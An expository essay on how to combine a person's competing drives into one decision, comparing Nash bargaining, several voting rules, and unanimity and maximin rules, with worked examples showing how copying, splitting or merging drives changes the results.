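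Splitting a drive can also introduce an error if the modeller copies its disagreement utility to each part instead of dividing it between them. Suppose that without an agreement, comfort would get 0.2 of the free time and ambition would get none. The drives share the remaining 0.8 equally, so ambition gets 0.4. If comfort is then split into naps and television, their disagreement utilities should add up to 0.2. If the modeller gives each of them 0.2, only 0.6 is left to share, and ambition's half is 0.3. It is safest to describe the disagreement point as a concrete outcome and ask how much each drive gets from it.

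Another drawback of an anti-utopia point is that bad options can move it. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Abdullah awards grants and is unsure whether only humans have moral status or all sentient creatures do. His applications have the following values under each theory.

| Application | All sentient creatures | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
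| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Both theories rank the rat experiment below eradicating the disease, but adding it as an option can still change what Abdullah should choose. Suppose he has equal credence in the two theories and measures gains from the lowest value in each column. Without the rat experiment, the lowest values are 10 and 0. Eradicating the disease has gains of 5 and 9, with a product of 45, while cash and leaflets each have a product of zero. With the rat experiment, the lowest values are −50 and 0. Cash now has a product of 60 × 10 = 600, against 65 × 9 = 585 for eradicating the disease, so Abdullah should switch to cash.

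Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the lowest values only from options that no other option beats according to every theory, which excludes the rat experiment. They add that summing utilities has the same problem if the theories' ranges are used to put them on a common scale, and that the same remedy works there. Copying a drive doesn't affect this remedy, because the copy ranks the options as the original does and so doesn't change which ones are beaten.

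### Objections to multiplying

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt develop the Nash approach but tentatively conclude that it is inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choice-worthiness. One reason is how it handles compromise. Many people who are torn between two charities want to split their donation, and the Nash solution recommends that. But if utilities are linear, it ranks the split equally with a lottery that gives everything to one charity, with chances that match the split, because each theory's expected utility is the same. In the free-time example, halving the time is no better than tossing a coin and giving all of it to the winner. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split would be happy with the coin.

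The result also depends on the curvature of the utilities. In a variant of Kıbrıs's tariff example, the candidate country's payoff is the square root of the tariff *t*, and the European Union's is still 1 − *t*. The Nash tariff falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Adding a copy of the Union to the original example has the same effect, because √*t* × (1 − *t*) is the square root of *t*(1 − *t*)², so both are largest at the same tariff. A modeller who gives one drive a curved utility and another a linear one can therefore shift the result as much as an unnoticed duplicate would.

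Lloyd uses this to argue that the Nash approach doesn't reliably deliver the 60/40 split between charities. For instance, if the value of health spending is the square root of its share, the theory with 60 per cent credence gets only 43 per cent of the money. This is less clearly a fault for drives. If the first few hours largely satisfy ambition, there is some reason to give the later hours to comfort.

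A more serious difficulty is how to separate one decision from the next, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the problem of small worlds. In their example, Jenny faces two choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give a million dollars either to homeless people or to work on reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in two moral theories. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one person and strongly favours funding the work on extinction risk. Common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours giving to homeless people.

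Each choice has two options, which the theories rank in opposite orders. If Jenny makes the choices separately, then under the Nash approach she should toss a fair coin for each. If she makes them together, she has four options. Letting the two die and funding the work on extinction is worth 9 on both theories, while each theory's top option is worth 10 on that theory and −10 on the other. Measured from −10, the compromise gains 19 on each theory, while the product of gains for each top option is zero, so she should choose the compromise.

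A person whose ambition is mostly about the job and whose comfort is mostly about the flat is in the same position. Under the Nash solution, they should toss coins if they choose the job and the flat separately, but not if they choose both at once. Under a sum with fixed scales, this makes no difference as long as the value of the job doesn't depend on the flat. So with the Nash solution, the number of entries for a motive is harmless, but the number of decisions affects the result, and whoever describes the person largely chooses that number too.

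Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think the best argument against their verdict concerns fanaticism, where a theory with a tiny credence but enormous stakes determines the decision. The Nash approach resists this somewhat better than a sum does. A fondness for window seats would dominate a sum if its utilities ran into the thousands, but multiplying all its gains by a thousand doesn't change the Nash solution. The protection is incomplete, since a stronger drive can still lose to a weaker one if disagreement would be disastrous only for the stronger drive.

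The choice between adding utilities and bargaining seems less clear for drives than for moral theories. Adding utilities avoids the problem of small worlds only if someone has first put drives such as ambition and comfort on a common scale, and someone must still identify which drives are copies of others. The weighted Nash solution requires neither step, but it requires a disagreement point and a sensible way of grouping decisions.

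### One wish for comfort, or one for each evening

Some advocates of Nash bargaining between the parts of a person recommend splitting a drive whose wishes concern only the present occasion. In an invented example, a woman gives a weight of 2/3 to finishing her novel and 1/3 to comfort. Half of her evenings are ordinary, and the other half are good evenings, when she writes twice as fast. Let *p* be the share of an ordinary evening that she spends writing, and *q* the share of a good one. Over one evening of each kind, the novel's gain is *p* + 2*q* and comfort's is (1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*). The weighted Nash solution is *p* = 0 and *q* = 1, so she rests on ordinary evenings and spends all of the good ones writing.

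One might object that on a good evening her wish to relax gets nothing, and that rest on some other evening doesn't satisfy it. The proposed remedy is to list a separate wish to relax for each kind of evening, each with weight 1/6. The solution becomes *p* = 1/2 and *q* = 3/4, so she gets some rest every evening.

This is a case of refining, since the two wishes favour different plans, and the result changes even though the total weight is conserved. The novel's gain is 2 under either plan, but the longer list reduces her total rest over the two evenings from one evening to three quarters of an evening. If she cares how much she rests over the month and not on which evenings, the longer list makes her give up rest without writing any more. If she minds each evening that she spends entirely at her desk, the shorter list leaves out a real complaint. She can find out which is true by asking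 herself whether she would trade a free hour tonight for slightly more than an hour next week. She can't tell from the exponents, because comfort has a total weight of 1/3 on both lists.

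## Letting the drives vote

Nash bargaining works without a common scale for the drives, but we still have to know how much each drive gains from each option. Often a person knows only how each drive ranks the options. They may be sure that comfort favours home, then part-time work, then the post, but not know whether part-time work is nearly as comfortable as home or nearly as tiring as the post. In that case, we can treat each drive's ranking as a ballot and hold an election among the options.

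*Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, applies voting to moral theories that rank options but don't measure how much better one is than another. Each theory's vote counts in proportion to the person's credence in it.

### Five voting rules

- Plurality. The option with the most first places wins.
- Borda. On each ballot, an option gets one point for every option below it. The option with the most points wins.
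- Instant runoff, also known as the alternative vote. The option with the fewest first places drops out and its ballots pass on, until one option is left.
- Ranked Pairs. Compare the options two at a time and note the margin of each majority. Starting with the largest margin, accept each result unless it contradicts the results already accepted. The option at the top of the resulting ranking wins.
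- Schulze. A path from one option to another is a series of pairwise comparisons, and it is as strong as its smallest margin. An option wins if its strongest path to every other option is at least as strong as the strongest path back.

Ranked Pairs and Schulze are Condorcet rules, which means that if one option beats every other option in pairwise votes, they choose it.

Plurality uses the least information. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty*, a judge named Julia believes that a defendant is innocent, but a crowd will riot if she acquits him. A theory with 35 per cent of her credence ranks a guilty verdict first, a retrial second and an acquittal last. The other two theories both rank the guilty verdict last, but one, with 34 per cent, ranks the retrial first, and the other, with 31 per cent, ranks the acquittal first. Under plurality she convicts him, although theories with 65 per cent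 of her credence rank that verdict last. The other four rules choose the retrial.

### How a worse version of an option can change the winner

Suppose five drives vote between home and a demanding post. Three prefer home, so home wins. The employer then offers the same post at slightly lower pay, and every drive ranks this offer directly below the original one. The Borda points are now:

| Ballots | Home | Post | Post at lower pay |
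|---|---|---|---|
| Three drives: home, post, lower pay | 2 each | 1 each | 0 |
| Two drives: post, lower pay, home | 0 | 2 each | 1 each |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

The post wins by 7 to 6, although no drive has changed how it ranks home against the post. The new offer sits between them on two ballots, so the post's lead there grows from one point to two. Home still leads by one point on the other three. In the original example with ambition, comfort and family, home has 4 Borda points, part-time work 3 and the post 2. Adding three inferior versions of the post moves the post from last place to first, with 11 points to home's 10.

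Plurality has the opposite fault, because similar options split the vote. Tideman recalls standing for class treasurer at age 12 against a girl named Michelle. He nominated her best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

His criterion rules out both effects. A rule is independent of clones if removing any one option *x* from a set *C* of option clones, which every ballot ranks next to each other, has the following two properties:

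1. One of the clones wins before the removal if and only if one of the remaining clones wins after it.
2. An option outside *C* wins before the removal if and only if it wins after it.

Let *V*(*A*) be the set of winners when the options are *A*. The first condition is *C* ∩ *V*(*A*) ≠ ∅ ⇔ (*C* \ {*x*}) ∩ *V*(*A* \ {*x*}) ≠ ∅. The second is *y* ∈ *V*(*A*) ⇔ *y* ∈ *V*(*A* \ {*x*}) for every *y* outside *C*.

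Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, explain the criterion by picturing the options as locations in a space of attributes. If two options share a location, nobody has a reason to rank a third between them. A good rule should choose a location regardless of how many options are there. They acknowledge that options in different locations can also be clones by coincidence.

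### Which rules pass

Instant runoff is independent of clones. When one clone drops out, its ballots go to another clone, so the last clone left has the same first-place votes a single option would have had. Of the 13 older rules Tideman examined, the only other one to pass was GOCHA, which declares a tie whenever the leading options beat each other in a cycle. Two more rules pass when clones come in pairs but fail when they come in threes.

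Instant runoff has other faults. It can reject an option that beats every other option in pairwise votes, and moving an option up on a ballot can make that option lose.

Plurality and Borda are scoring rules, which give a fixed number of points for each position on a ballot. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer's *On the Axiomatic Characterization of Runoff Voting Rules* proves that no scoring rule is independent of clones, except the one that gives every position the same points. One step of the proof uses a balanced election. With three options and six voters, for example, each option can be ranked first twice, second twice and last twice, so all three tie. If two clones replace one option, and each clone is ranked first once and last once, the clones lose under plurality because the other options still have two first places each.

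Freeman and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, instant runoff is the only clone-independent rule among those that repeatedly eliminate the option with the lowest score. They think independence of clones matters especially for choices among plans. In their example, a robot can cross a stream in rain boots or walk to a bridge. The voters are algorithms that rank the plans by criteria such as speed and the risk of getting wet, so these voters are more like drives than citizens. Starting with the left boot and starting with the right could count as two plans, but this shouldn't affect whether the robot takes the bridge.

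Tideman designed Ranked Pairs to be a Condorcet rule that is also independent of clones, but he could prove its independence only when certain ties were absent. Zavist and Tideman found a counterexample with nine voters and seven candidates, in which every margin is 1 or 3. In it, one candidate can win when two clones are on the ballot but can't win after one of the clones leaves. Their repair uses one voter's ranking to break ties between pairs. Pairs containing that voter's top candidate come first, ordered by how the voter ranks the other candidate, then the remaining pairs containing the voter's second candidate, and so on. With this change, Ranked Pairs is completely independent of clones, as is Schulze.

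Margins rarely tie in large elections, but with three equally weighted drives every margin is 1 or 3. Suppose ambition ranks the options post, part-time work, home; comfort ranks them part-time work, home, post; and family ranks them home, post, part-time work. The post beats part-time work, part-time work beats home, and home beats the post, each by two to one. If ambition is the tie-breaker, the comparison of the post with part-time work comes first and puts the post above part-time work. The comparison of the post with home comes next and puts home above the post. Home therefore wins, although ambition ranks it last. If comfort or family breaks the ties, that drive's least favourite option also wins. A modeller who made the most important drive the tie-breaker in order to favour it would achieve the opposite here.

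### Why these rules don't protect against copied drives

With only two options, all five rules choose the one that most drives prefer. Suppose *m* drives prefer home and *n* prefer the post, where *m* is greater than *n* and *n* is at least one. If we replace one drive that prefers the post with *k* copies of itself, the post gets *n* − 1 + *k* votes. It wins when *k* is greater than *m* − *n* + 1. Independence of clones can't prevent this, because the options stay the same.

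Under Condorcet rules, copying a drive can even make the result worse for that drive. In another example from *Moral Uncertainty*, a military commander is choosing between four plans, A to D, and has some credence in each of five moral views. The table shows her credence in each view as a number of ballots, before and after she hears new arguments for the fifth view.

| View | Ballots before | Ballots after | Ranking |
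|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 5 | A, B, C, D |
| Second | 3 | 3 | D, A, B, C |
| Third | 3 | 3 | D, A, C, B |
| Fourth | 4 | 4 | B, C, D, A |
| Fifth | 1 | 5 | C, D, B, A |

The book uses a Condorcet rule that chooses the option whose worst defeat is smallest. Plan D wins before the change and plan B wins after it, even though all the extra ballots went to the fifth view, which ranks D above B. Ranked Pairs and Schulze give the same two results. The book cites Moulin's proof that every Condorcet rule can behave this way. If the rows are drives, someone who enters a motive five times instead of once may get an option that the motive ranks lower.

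Borda doesn't have this fault, because every extra copy of a drive that prefers D to B raises D's total relative to B's. MacAskill gives this as his main reason for preferring Borda in the interview *will macaskill on normative uncertainty*. But Borda is, in his words, "extremely sensitive to how one individuates options", as the example of the lower-paid post showed.

MacAskill's remedy is to give each option a size, so that splitting an option doesn't increase its total size. A simple version scores an option on each ballot by adding up the sizes of the options below it and subtracting the sizes of those above it. If home has a size of 1/2 and the two posts have 1/4 each, home scores 0.5 and the better-paid post scores 0.75, so the post still wins. If every drive were indifferent between the two posts, each post would score −0.5 and home would win. This version therefore solves the problem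 for exact duplicates, but not for clones that the drives can tell apart.

### Weighting the ballots

Conserving weight keeps copied drives from changing the results of these votes, as it did with majority voting, because the five rules depend only on the share of ballots with each ranking. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) discusses a model of voting that records only these shares, not the individual voters. If ambition has three copies, we can keep its total weight at one third without a special counting method if we give each copy one ballot and give comfort and family three ballots each.

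Splitting a drive also leaves the result of the vote unchanged when the parts must divide the drive's gain, as long as their weights add up to the original weight. A third of a pay rise is worth less than all of it, but each part still ranks the options in the same order as the whole drive did.

The method has the same requirements as before. The modeller needs a total weight for each motive that doesn't depend on how many drives are listed, and must know which drives belong to the same motive. The parts of a split drive must also rank the options as the original drive did.

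Weights also bring back some of the comparison that rankings were supposed to avoid. The person has to say how much comfort matters compared with ambition, even though they no longer have to say how much comfort they would lose by taking the post.

### Choosing among versions of one plan

Independence of clones covers whether some version of a plan should win, but not which version. A stronger criterion, composition consistency, covers both. It requires voting on everything at once to give the same result as voting in two steps. First, we treat each set of clones as a single option and apply the rule. Then we apply the same rule to the members of the winning set.

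Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, show that instant runoff fails this test. Here is their example, with part-time work in the mornings and in the afternoons as the clones:

| Ballots | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | Mornings, afternoons, home, post |
| 2 | Afternoons, mornings, home, post |
| 4 | Home, post, afternoons, mornings |
| 3 | Post, afternoons, mornings, home |

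Afternoons has the fewest first places and drops out, which gives mornings five. The post drops out next, and its three ballots also pass to mornings, which beats home eight to four. But nine of the twelve ballots rank afternoons above mornings. If we vote in two steps, part-time work wins the first vote and afternoons wins the second.

Someone using instant runoff could therefore get one working schedule by first deciding whether to work part-time and then choosing the hours, and a different one by comparing all the options at once. A composition-consistent rule would give the same result either way, as long as no drive ranks another option between the two part-time schedules.

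Berker and colleagues prove that composition consistency implies independence of clones. They find that three clone-independent rules, Schulze, Split Cycle and Alternative-Smith, fail composition consistency. Ranked Pairs satisfies it if one fixed voter breaks ties, but then the rule no longer treats all voters alike. That is a serious objection in an election, but less so for drives, which have no right to equal treatment. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2014), in *Cloning in Elections*, note that all scoring rules fail composition consistency, as does the Copeland rule, which counts how many pairwise votes each option wins.

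Berker and colleagues give an efficient method for converting any other rule that treats the options alike into one that passes. The method finds sets of clones, applies the rule to those sets, and repeats the process within the winning set. The converted rule keeps several of the original's good properties, such as choosing an option that beats all the others.

Tideman had considered a simpler method that looks for clones first, but found it unsatisfying. If one ballot changes so that another option comes between two clones, they stop being clones and suddenly lose their special treatment. The converted rules also depend on exact clones, so they have the same problem, as did merging only identical drives.

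Suppose the drives related to work would choose part-time work if they voted alone, and so would the drives related to home. It seems reasonable that the two groups should also choose it when they vote together, a property called population-consistency. Brandl and Brandt prove that, under mild conditions, no rule that chooses winners without assigning them probabilities has both this property and independence of clones. With such a rule, either adding another version of an option can change the result, or two groups can each choose an option but reject it when they vote together.

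Rules that choose a lottery over the options can avoid the conflict. Brandl and Brandt prove that exactly one such rule, called maximal lotteries, has both population-consistency and composition consistency. It sets the probabilities so that no option beats the lottery's result by a positive margin on average. If one option beats every other, it wins with certainty. In the three-way cycle among the post, part-time work and home, each option gets a probability of 1/3. If home has two versions that are clones, together they still get 1/3, all of which goes to the version that more drives prefer. Many people would hesitate to choose a job by lottery. And copying a drive can still change the result, because with two options this rule chooses the one the majority prefers unless there is a tie.

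### Options that are nearly clones

Most similar options aren't exact clones, because some drive will rank another option between them. In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Théo Delemazure uses two measures of how close a pair of options is to being clones. The deletion measure, *α*, is the share of voters who rank something between the two options. The swap measure, *β*, is the average number of options that voters rank between them.

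Suppose five drives rank four options. If four drives rank mornings and afternoons next to each other and the fifth puts the other two options between them, the deletion measure *α* is 1/5 and the swap measure *β* is 2/5. If instead three drives rank them next to each other and the other two each put one option between them, both measures are 2/5. Mornings and afternoons are therefore less alike in the second case by *α*, but equally alike in both cases by *β*.

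Delemazure first asks for a version of Tideman's criterion with approximate clones in place of exact ones. Every rule that follows the majority when there are two options fails this for any *α* or *β* above zero. Three drives are enough to show the problem. The first drive's ranking is A, B, C; the second's is C, B, A; and the third's is A, C, B. B and C are exact clones, and only the third ranking puts C between A and B.

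Every possible winner leads to a contradiction. If A wins, removing A should make B win, but C beats B by two to one. If B wins, removing B should make C win, but A beats C. If C wins, removing C should make B win, but A beats B. The argument still works if we add equal numbers of the first two ballots, so the third can be as small a share of the total as we like.

This requirement may be too strong, since the third drive ranks A first and B last, which makes B a poor substitute for A by that drive's ranking. Delemazure therefore tries a weaker one: for at least one of the two near-clones, removing it must not change whether either near-clone wins or which other options win. With four or more options, instant runoff, Ranked Pairs and Schulze fail even this weaker requirement, however small *α* and *β* are.

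The results are better with three options, provided the rule produces a single winner. Instant runoff then meets the weaker requirement if at most a third of the voters separate the pair, but not always if more do. Ranked Pairs and Schulze always meet it with three options. With an odd number of voters, they also meet it for longer lists if the Smith set, the smallest group of options that each beat every option outside the group, has at most three members.

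### From elections to a handful of drives

The negative result for four options might matter only in large elections. In Delemazure's example for instant runoff, four voters out of 4*k* + 5 separate the near-clones, so *α* falls below 0.05 only when there are at least 81 voters. With five equally weighted drives, *α* is either zero or at least 0.2.

But those voters have only six different rankings between them, so six drives with the right weights would produce the same result. Four would have about a quarter of the weight each, and the two that separate the near-clones would have about 2.5 per cent each. A person with a few strong motives and two weak ones could be in this position, so the theorem does apply to short lists of drives.

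How often the problem arises is a separate question. Delemazure examined three collections of real rankings:

- 1,070 local elections in Scotland, with 3 to 14 candidates and between 43 and 2,905 complete ballots each. None had exact clones. In the closest pair in each election, an average of 24 per cent of voters separated the two candidates. The closest pairs were mostly members of the same party.
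- 2,581 votes by groups of five people, or mini-juries, who each ranked four statements that a language model had written to sum up the group's opinions. Exact clones appeared in 36.5 per cent of the votes, against 17.3 per cent in random rankings of the same size.
- 48 figure skating competitions, with 7 to 9 judges and 14 to 30 skaters. Exact clones appeared in 46 per cent of them.

Delemazure then removed candidates and checked how often the results met the stronger requirement. For near-clones that at most 20 per cent of voters separated, the success rates were:

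| Rule | Scottish elections | Mini-juries | Figure skating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 94% | 85% | 100% |
| Ranked Pairs | 94% | 83% | 100% |
| Borda | 84% | 71% | 100% |
| Plurality | 84% | 73% | 100% |

Instant runoff and Ranked Pairs thus do better than Borda and plurality even where they offer no guarantee. The skating results provide little evidence about the rules, because most competitions had a clear winner and removing another skater rarely changed who won.

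The mini-juries, with five voters each, are the closest in size to a list of drives. For them, a near-clone in the table is a pair of options that exactly one voter separated by ranking another option between them. Removing one of the pair still changed the result about one time in six under instant runoff or Ranked Pairs. Adding a similar option to a short list might therefore change the result under either rule.

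However, we can't infer from these percentages how often it would matter for drives. Skating judges watch the same performance and tend to agree, while a person usually lists drives because they conflict. The mini-juries ranked statements written to win the group's agreement, not careers or ways of spending a weekend. Delemazure also didn't add copies of any voter, so the success rates apply only to changes in the list of options.

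## Rules that do not count drives

Conserved weights keep copies of a drive from changing the result of a sum, a Nash product or a vote, but only if someone has already identified the copies. A few rules don't require this step, because their results don't depend on how many drives share a preference.

### Unanimity

The most cautious of these rules ranks one option above another only if no drive objects. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) gives the general form. If *U* is a set of utility functions, here one for each drive, then

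*x* is at least as good as *y* if and only if *u*(*x*) ≥ *u*(*y*) for every *u* in *U*.

Under the Pareto rule, *x* is better than *y* if its utility is at least as high for every drive and strictly higher for at least one. If two drives disagree, the rule leaves the options unranked, which is different from calling them equally good.

A set contains each function only once, so entering ambition three times doesn't change *U*. Dividing ambition into thirds doesn't matter either, since a third of a larger number is still larger than a third of a smaller one. But in the original example, ambition ranks the post, home and part-time work in the opposite order from comfort, so unanimity doesn't rank any of them above another. It can only reject options such as the same post at lower pay.

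Splitting a drive can end unanimous agreement, because one of the new drives may disagree with the rest. Suppose a job at a local firm is worth 0.6 to ambition, 0.65 to comfort and 0.7 to family, while part-time work is worth 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. All three drives prefer the job. If we split ambition into money, status and mastery, the job might be worth 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 to them, which still averages to 0.6. But if part-time work is worth 0.8 to mastery, the drives no longer all prefer the job.

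If *k* drives judged a pair of options independently and at random, they would all agree with probability 2^(1−*k*). That is 1/2 for two drives, 1/16 for five and 1/512 for ten. Facets of one motive usually agree more often than that, so the probability should fall more slowly as a motive is split into more drives.

Under unanimity, splitting a drive can remove a ranking but can't reverse it, provided the drive's utility is a weighted average of its facets' utilities. Ambition, for example, then accepts whatever all its facets accept. Under headcount addition or majority voting, splitting a drive can reverse a ranking.

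Even small disagreements can leave the rule unable to rank many options. *Indecisiveness in behavioral welfare economics* (Mandler 2014) applies unanimity to the different preferences that one person shows in different circumstances. An example in Mandler's 2008 draft concerns people who demand more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. Someone might pay at most 5 euros for an extra hour of quiet but refuse to sell one for less than 10. At 7 euros, neither buying nor selling counts as an improvement. Mandler shows that in a society of such people, slight disagreement within each person can make every distribution of goods Pareto optimal, meaning that no change would benefit someone without harming someone else. The criterion then gives a policymaker no reason to correct a small distortion.

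### Subagents with vetoes

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, treats this indecision as a reason to describe people as groups of subagents. In his example, an agent won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. No ordinary utility function over toppings describes this behaviour. Yet nobody can exploit the agent through a circle of trades, because it keeps what it has. It behaves like a committee in which one member wants pepperoni, another wants mushrooms, and each can veto a trade.

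With finitely many options, a committee of this kind can represent any preferences that contain no cycles. The minimum number of members needed is the order dimension of the preferences, so behaviour sets a minimum number of drives in this model. In the original example the minimum is two, because comfort and family rank the options alike and would veto the same changes. There is no maximum, because we can add drives without changing the result. For example, "private life", the average of comfort and family, would never veto a change that both of them accept.

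Wentworth proposes that in most situations people behave approximately as such a committee would. Being able to represent someone's preferences as a committee's is, by itself, weak evidence that their mind contains subagents, since it requires only that the preferences be incomplete and free of cycles.

The committee favours whatever the person is already doing. If they have the demanding post, they keep it because ambition vetoes leaving, and if they are at home, they stay there because comfort vetoes taking the post. The committee gives no answer for someone who has just finished university and must choose between the two.

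### Bargaining away the vetoes

Nate Soares later persuaded Wentworth to change his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that the members of such a committee can all do better by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes. In their example, David and John share a pizza and sometimes get the chance to exchange it.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
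| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

To illustrate what a contract can achieve, suppose some invented odds: a quarter of the time they have mushroom and can exchange it for anchovy, and otherwise they have anchovy and can exchange it for pepperoni. With both vetoes, David's expected utility is 2.5 and John's is 1.25. If both gave up their vetoes, David's would fall to 2.25, because they would have anchovy much less often. Under a contract, John could always give way while David gives way a third of the time. They would then have anchovy three quarters of the time, as with both vetoes, but pepperoni instead of mushroom the rest of the time. This would raise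 David's expected utility to 2.75 and John's to 1.5.

Wentworth and Lorell claim that the committee can make a contract like this whenever it prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. A committee that keeps making these contracts until none remain ends up with complete preferences, like a single agent with one utility function. They offer the argument as a sketch, and it assumes that the members share the same beliefs about which exchanges will come up.

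Unlike unanimity, the contract requires a specific set of weights. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that if an agent can choose between policies by lottery, a policy is Pareto optimal for those it serves exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of their expected utilities. With only ambition and comfort on the list, home has the highest weighted sum if ambition's weight is below 0.4, part-time work if it is between 0.4 and 0.5, and the post if it is above 0.5. Unanimity ruled out none of the three options because it accepts a ranking only if it holds for every possible weight.

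The vetoes don't determine which contract the drives agree on. Wentworth and Lorell say that "all we have left is a bargaining problem". In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, Soares agrees that utility functions alone can't settle it and says we also need something like each agent's view of what is fair. Copying a drive made no difference while the committee left the difficult choices unmade, but it matters again once the committee has to make them. If the contract maximises the unweighted Nash product, entering comfort twice will shift it towards comfort, as it did when the drives divided free time.

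Even fixed weights may be too simple. Critch and Russell describe Alice, who is 90 per cent sure that a cake will be red, and Bob, who is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Both therefore expect 27 from a deal that gives the whole cake to whoever is right, but only 20 from splitting it. In general, the weights in an optimal policy shift towards the party whose predictions turn out better. A modeller who gives ambition and comfort different forecasts of life in the post would need weights that shift in the same way.

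Petersen (2023) argues in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that incomplete preferences don't have to lead to losses. Suppose someone can't rank home against the post, whether or not the post comes with a pay rise. If they consider only one step at a time, they might give up the better-paid post for home and later leave home for the post at its old pay. Under Petersen's rule, they compare whole plans and discard any that is worse than another available plan. They may then end up at home or in the better-paid post, but not in the post at its old pay.

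Wentworth objected in the discussion that once such an agent has picked a plan, it acts as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replied that the agent might choose differently the next time. Treating home and the better-paid post as equally good would also wrongly predict that this person would prefer a slightly nicer home to the post. Petersen seems right that avoiding losses doesn't commit anyone to permanent weights. But this rule gives a person who has to choose a career once only a shortlist, and they must pick from it arbitrarily.

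### Protecting the worst-off drive

Maximin chooses the option whose lowest utility across the drives is highest. The egalitarian bargaining solution applies the same idea to gains over a disagreement point. In the original example, the lowest utilities are 0.2 for the post, 0.2 for home and 0.5 for part-time work, so part-time work wins. Copying ambition only repeats utilities already in the table, so it can't change any option's lowest utility.

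Splitting a drive into facets, however, can change the result under maximin, which ranks options by their lowest utility. Suppose option P gives ambition 0.5 and comfort 0.6, while option H gives them 0.45 and 0.6. P wins, by 0.5 to 0.45. Now split comfort into ease and quiet, which get 0.9 and 0.3 under P and 0.6 each under H. Each pair still averages 0.6, but P's lowest utility is now 0.3, so H wins with 0.45. When the facets average to the drive's original utility, the lowest facet can't exceed it. Splitting can therefore lower the score of an option that gives the facets unequal utilities, but it can't raise any option's score.

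The same lists that changed the sums and votes at the start have these effects on maximin:

| How the list treats the drives | Lowest utility (post, home, part-time) | Maximin winner |
|---|---|---|
| Ambition, comfort, family | 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 | Part-time |
| Ambition copied three times | 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 | Part-time |
| Ambition divided into thirds | 0.2, 0.07, 0.17 | Post |
| Ambition refined into three facets | 0.2, 0.0, 0.2 | Tie between post and part-time |
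| Comfort and family merged | 0.25, 0.2, 0.5 | Part-time |

Dividing ambition changes the winner because each part gets only a third of the gain and therefore looks badly off.

Under maximin, a trivial drive can also determine the result. Suppose we add a liking for window seats, with a utility of 0.6 for the post, 0.9 for home and 0.1 for part-time work. This drive lowers the minimum utility of part-time work to 0.1, so maximin ranks that option last.

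Giving this drive a small weight in the usual way, by multiplying its utilities, makes the problem worse. A weight of 0.1 gives 0.06, 0.09 and 0.01, each the lowest score for its option, so window seats alone determine the result and home wins. A modeller can instead multiply each drive's shortfall from 1 by its weight, using 1 − *w*(1 − *u*) in place of *u*. With a weight of 0.1 for window seats and 1 for the other drives, window seats score at least 0.91 for every option and part-time work wins again. Under this formula, each copy of a drive must keep the full weight of the original. If two copies of ambition each had half its weight, home's lowest score would rise from 0.2 to 0.6, and home would tie with part-time work.

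### Breaking ties

Maximin ranks options only by the utility of the worst-off drive, so it can rank two options equally even when one is better for some drives and worse for none. Leximin avoids this by comparing the lowest utilities first, then the second-lowest if those are equal, and so on.

Copying a drive can break a tie under leximin. Suppose one option gives two drives utilities of 1 and 5, and another gives them 5 and 1. Leximin ranks the options equally. If we copy the first drive, the utilities in ascending order are 1, 1, 5 for the first option and 1, 5, 5 for the second, so the second option wins.

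Such ties are likely when people rate their drives in round numbers. In the original example, the post and home both have a lowest utility of 0.2. If part-time work is unavailable, leximin picks home, because its next-lowest utility is 0.8 and the post's is 0.3. Entering ambition twice gives home a second 0.2, so leximin picks the post.

### What immunity to copying rules out

These faults are hard to avoid in any rule that disregards copies and treats all drives alike. The relevant theorems concern a person who doesn't know which of several states of the world is the true one and has no probabilities for them. Maskin's *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (1979) applies some results of this kind to groups by replacing the states with individuals. We can instead replace the states with drives, so that splitting one state into two is like listing one drive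 twice.

Maskin presents a theorem by Arrow and Hurwicz about rules that rank the options consistently, ignore the labels of the states, respect a weak form of dominance and are unaffected by repeated states. Such rules can depend only on the best and worst outcomes of each option. For drives, only an option's highest and lowest utilities count. The post and home both range from 0.2 to 0.9, so every such rule ranks them equally, although two of the three drives strongly prefer home.

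In *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, Gustafsson (2022) proves that a stronger form of dominance makes the combination impossible. The proof uses only three options. Suppose X gives ambition 2 and comfort 1, and Y gives ambition 1 and comfort 2. By symmetry, X and Y are equally good. We then replace comfort with ease and quiet, each of which has the same utilities as comfort for both options, and add an option Z.

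| Option | Ambition | Ease | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If copying makes no difference and adding Z doesn't affect how X compares with Y, X and Y are still equally good. Y and Z differ only in having ambition and quiet swapped, so they are equally good too. X and Z must therefore be equally good. But Z is better than X for ease and no worse for the other drives, so it should rank higher.

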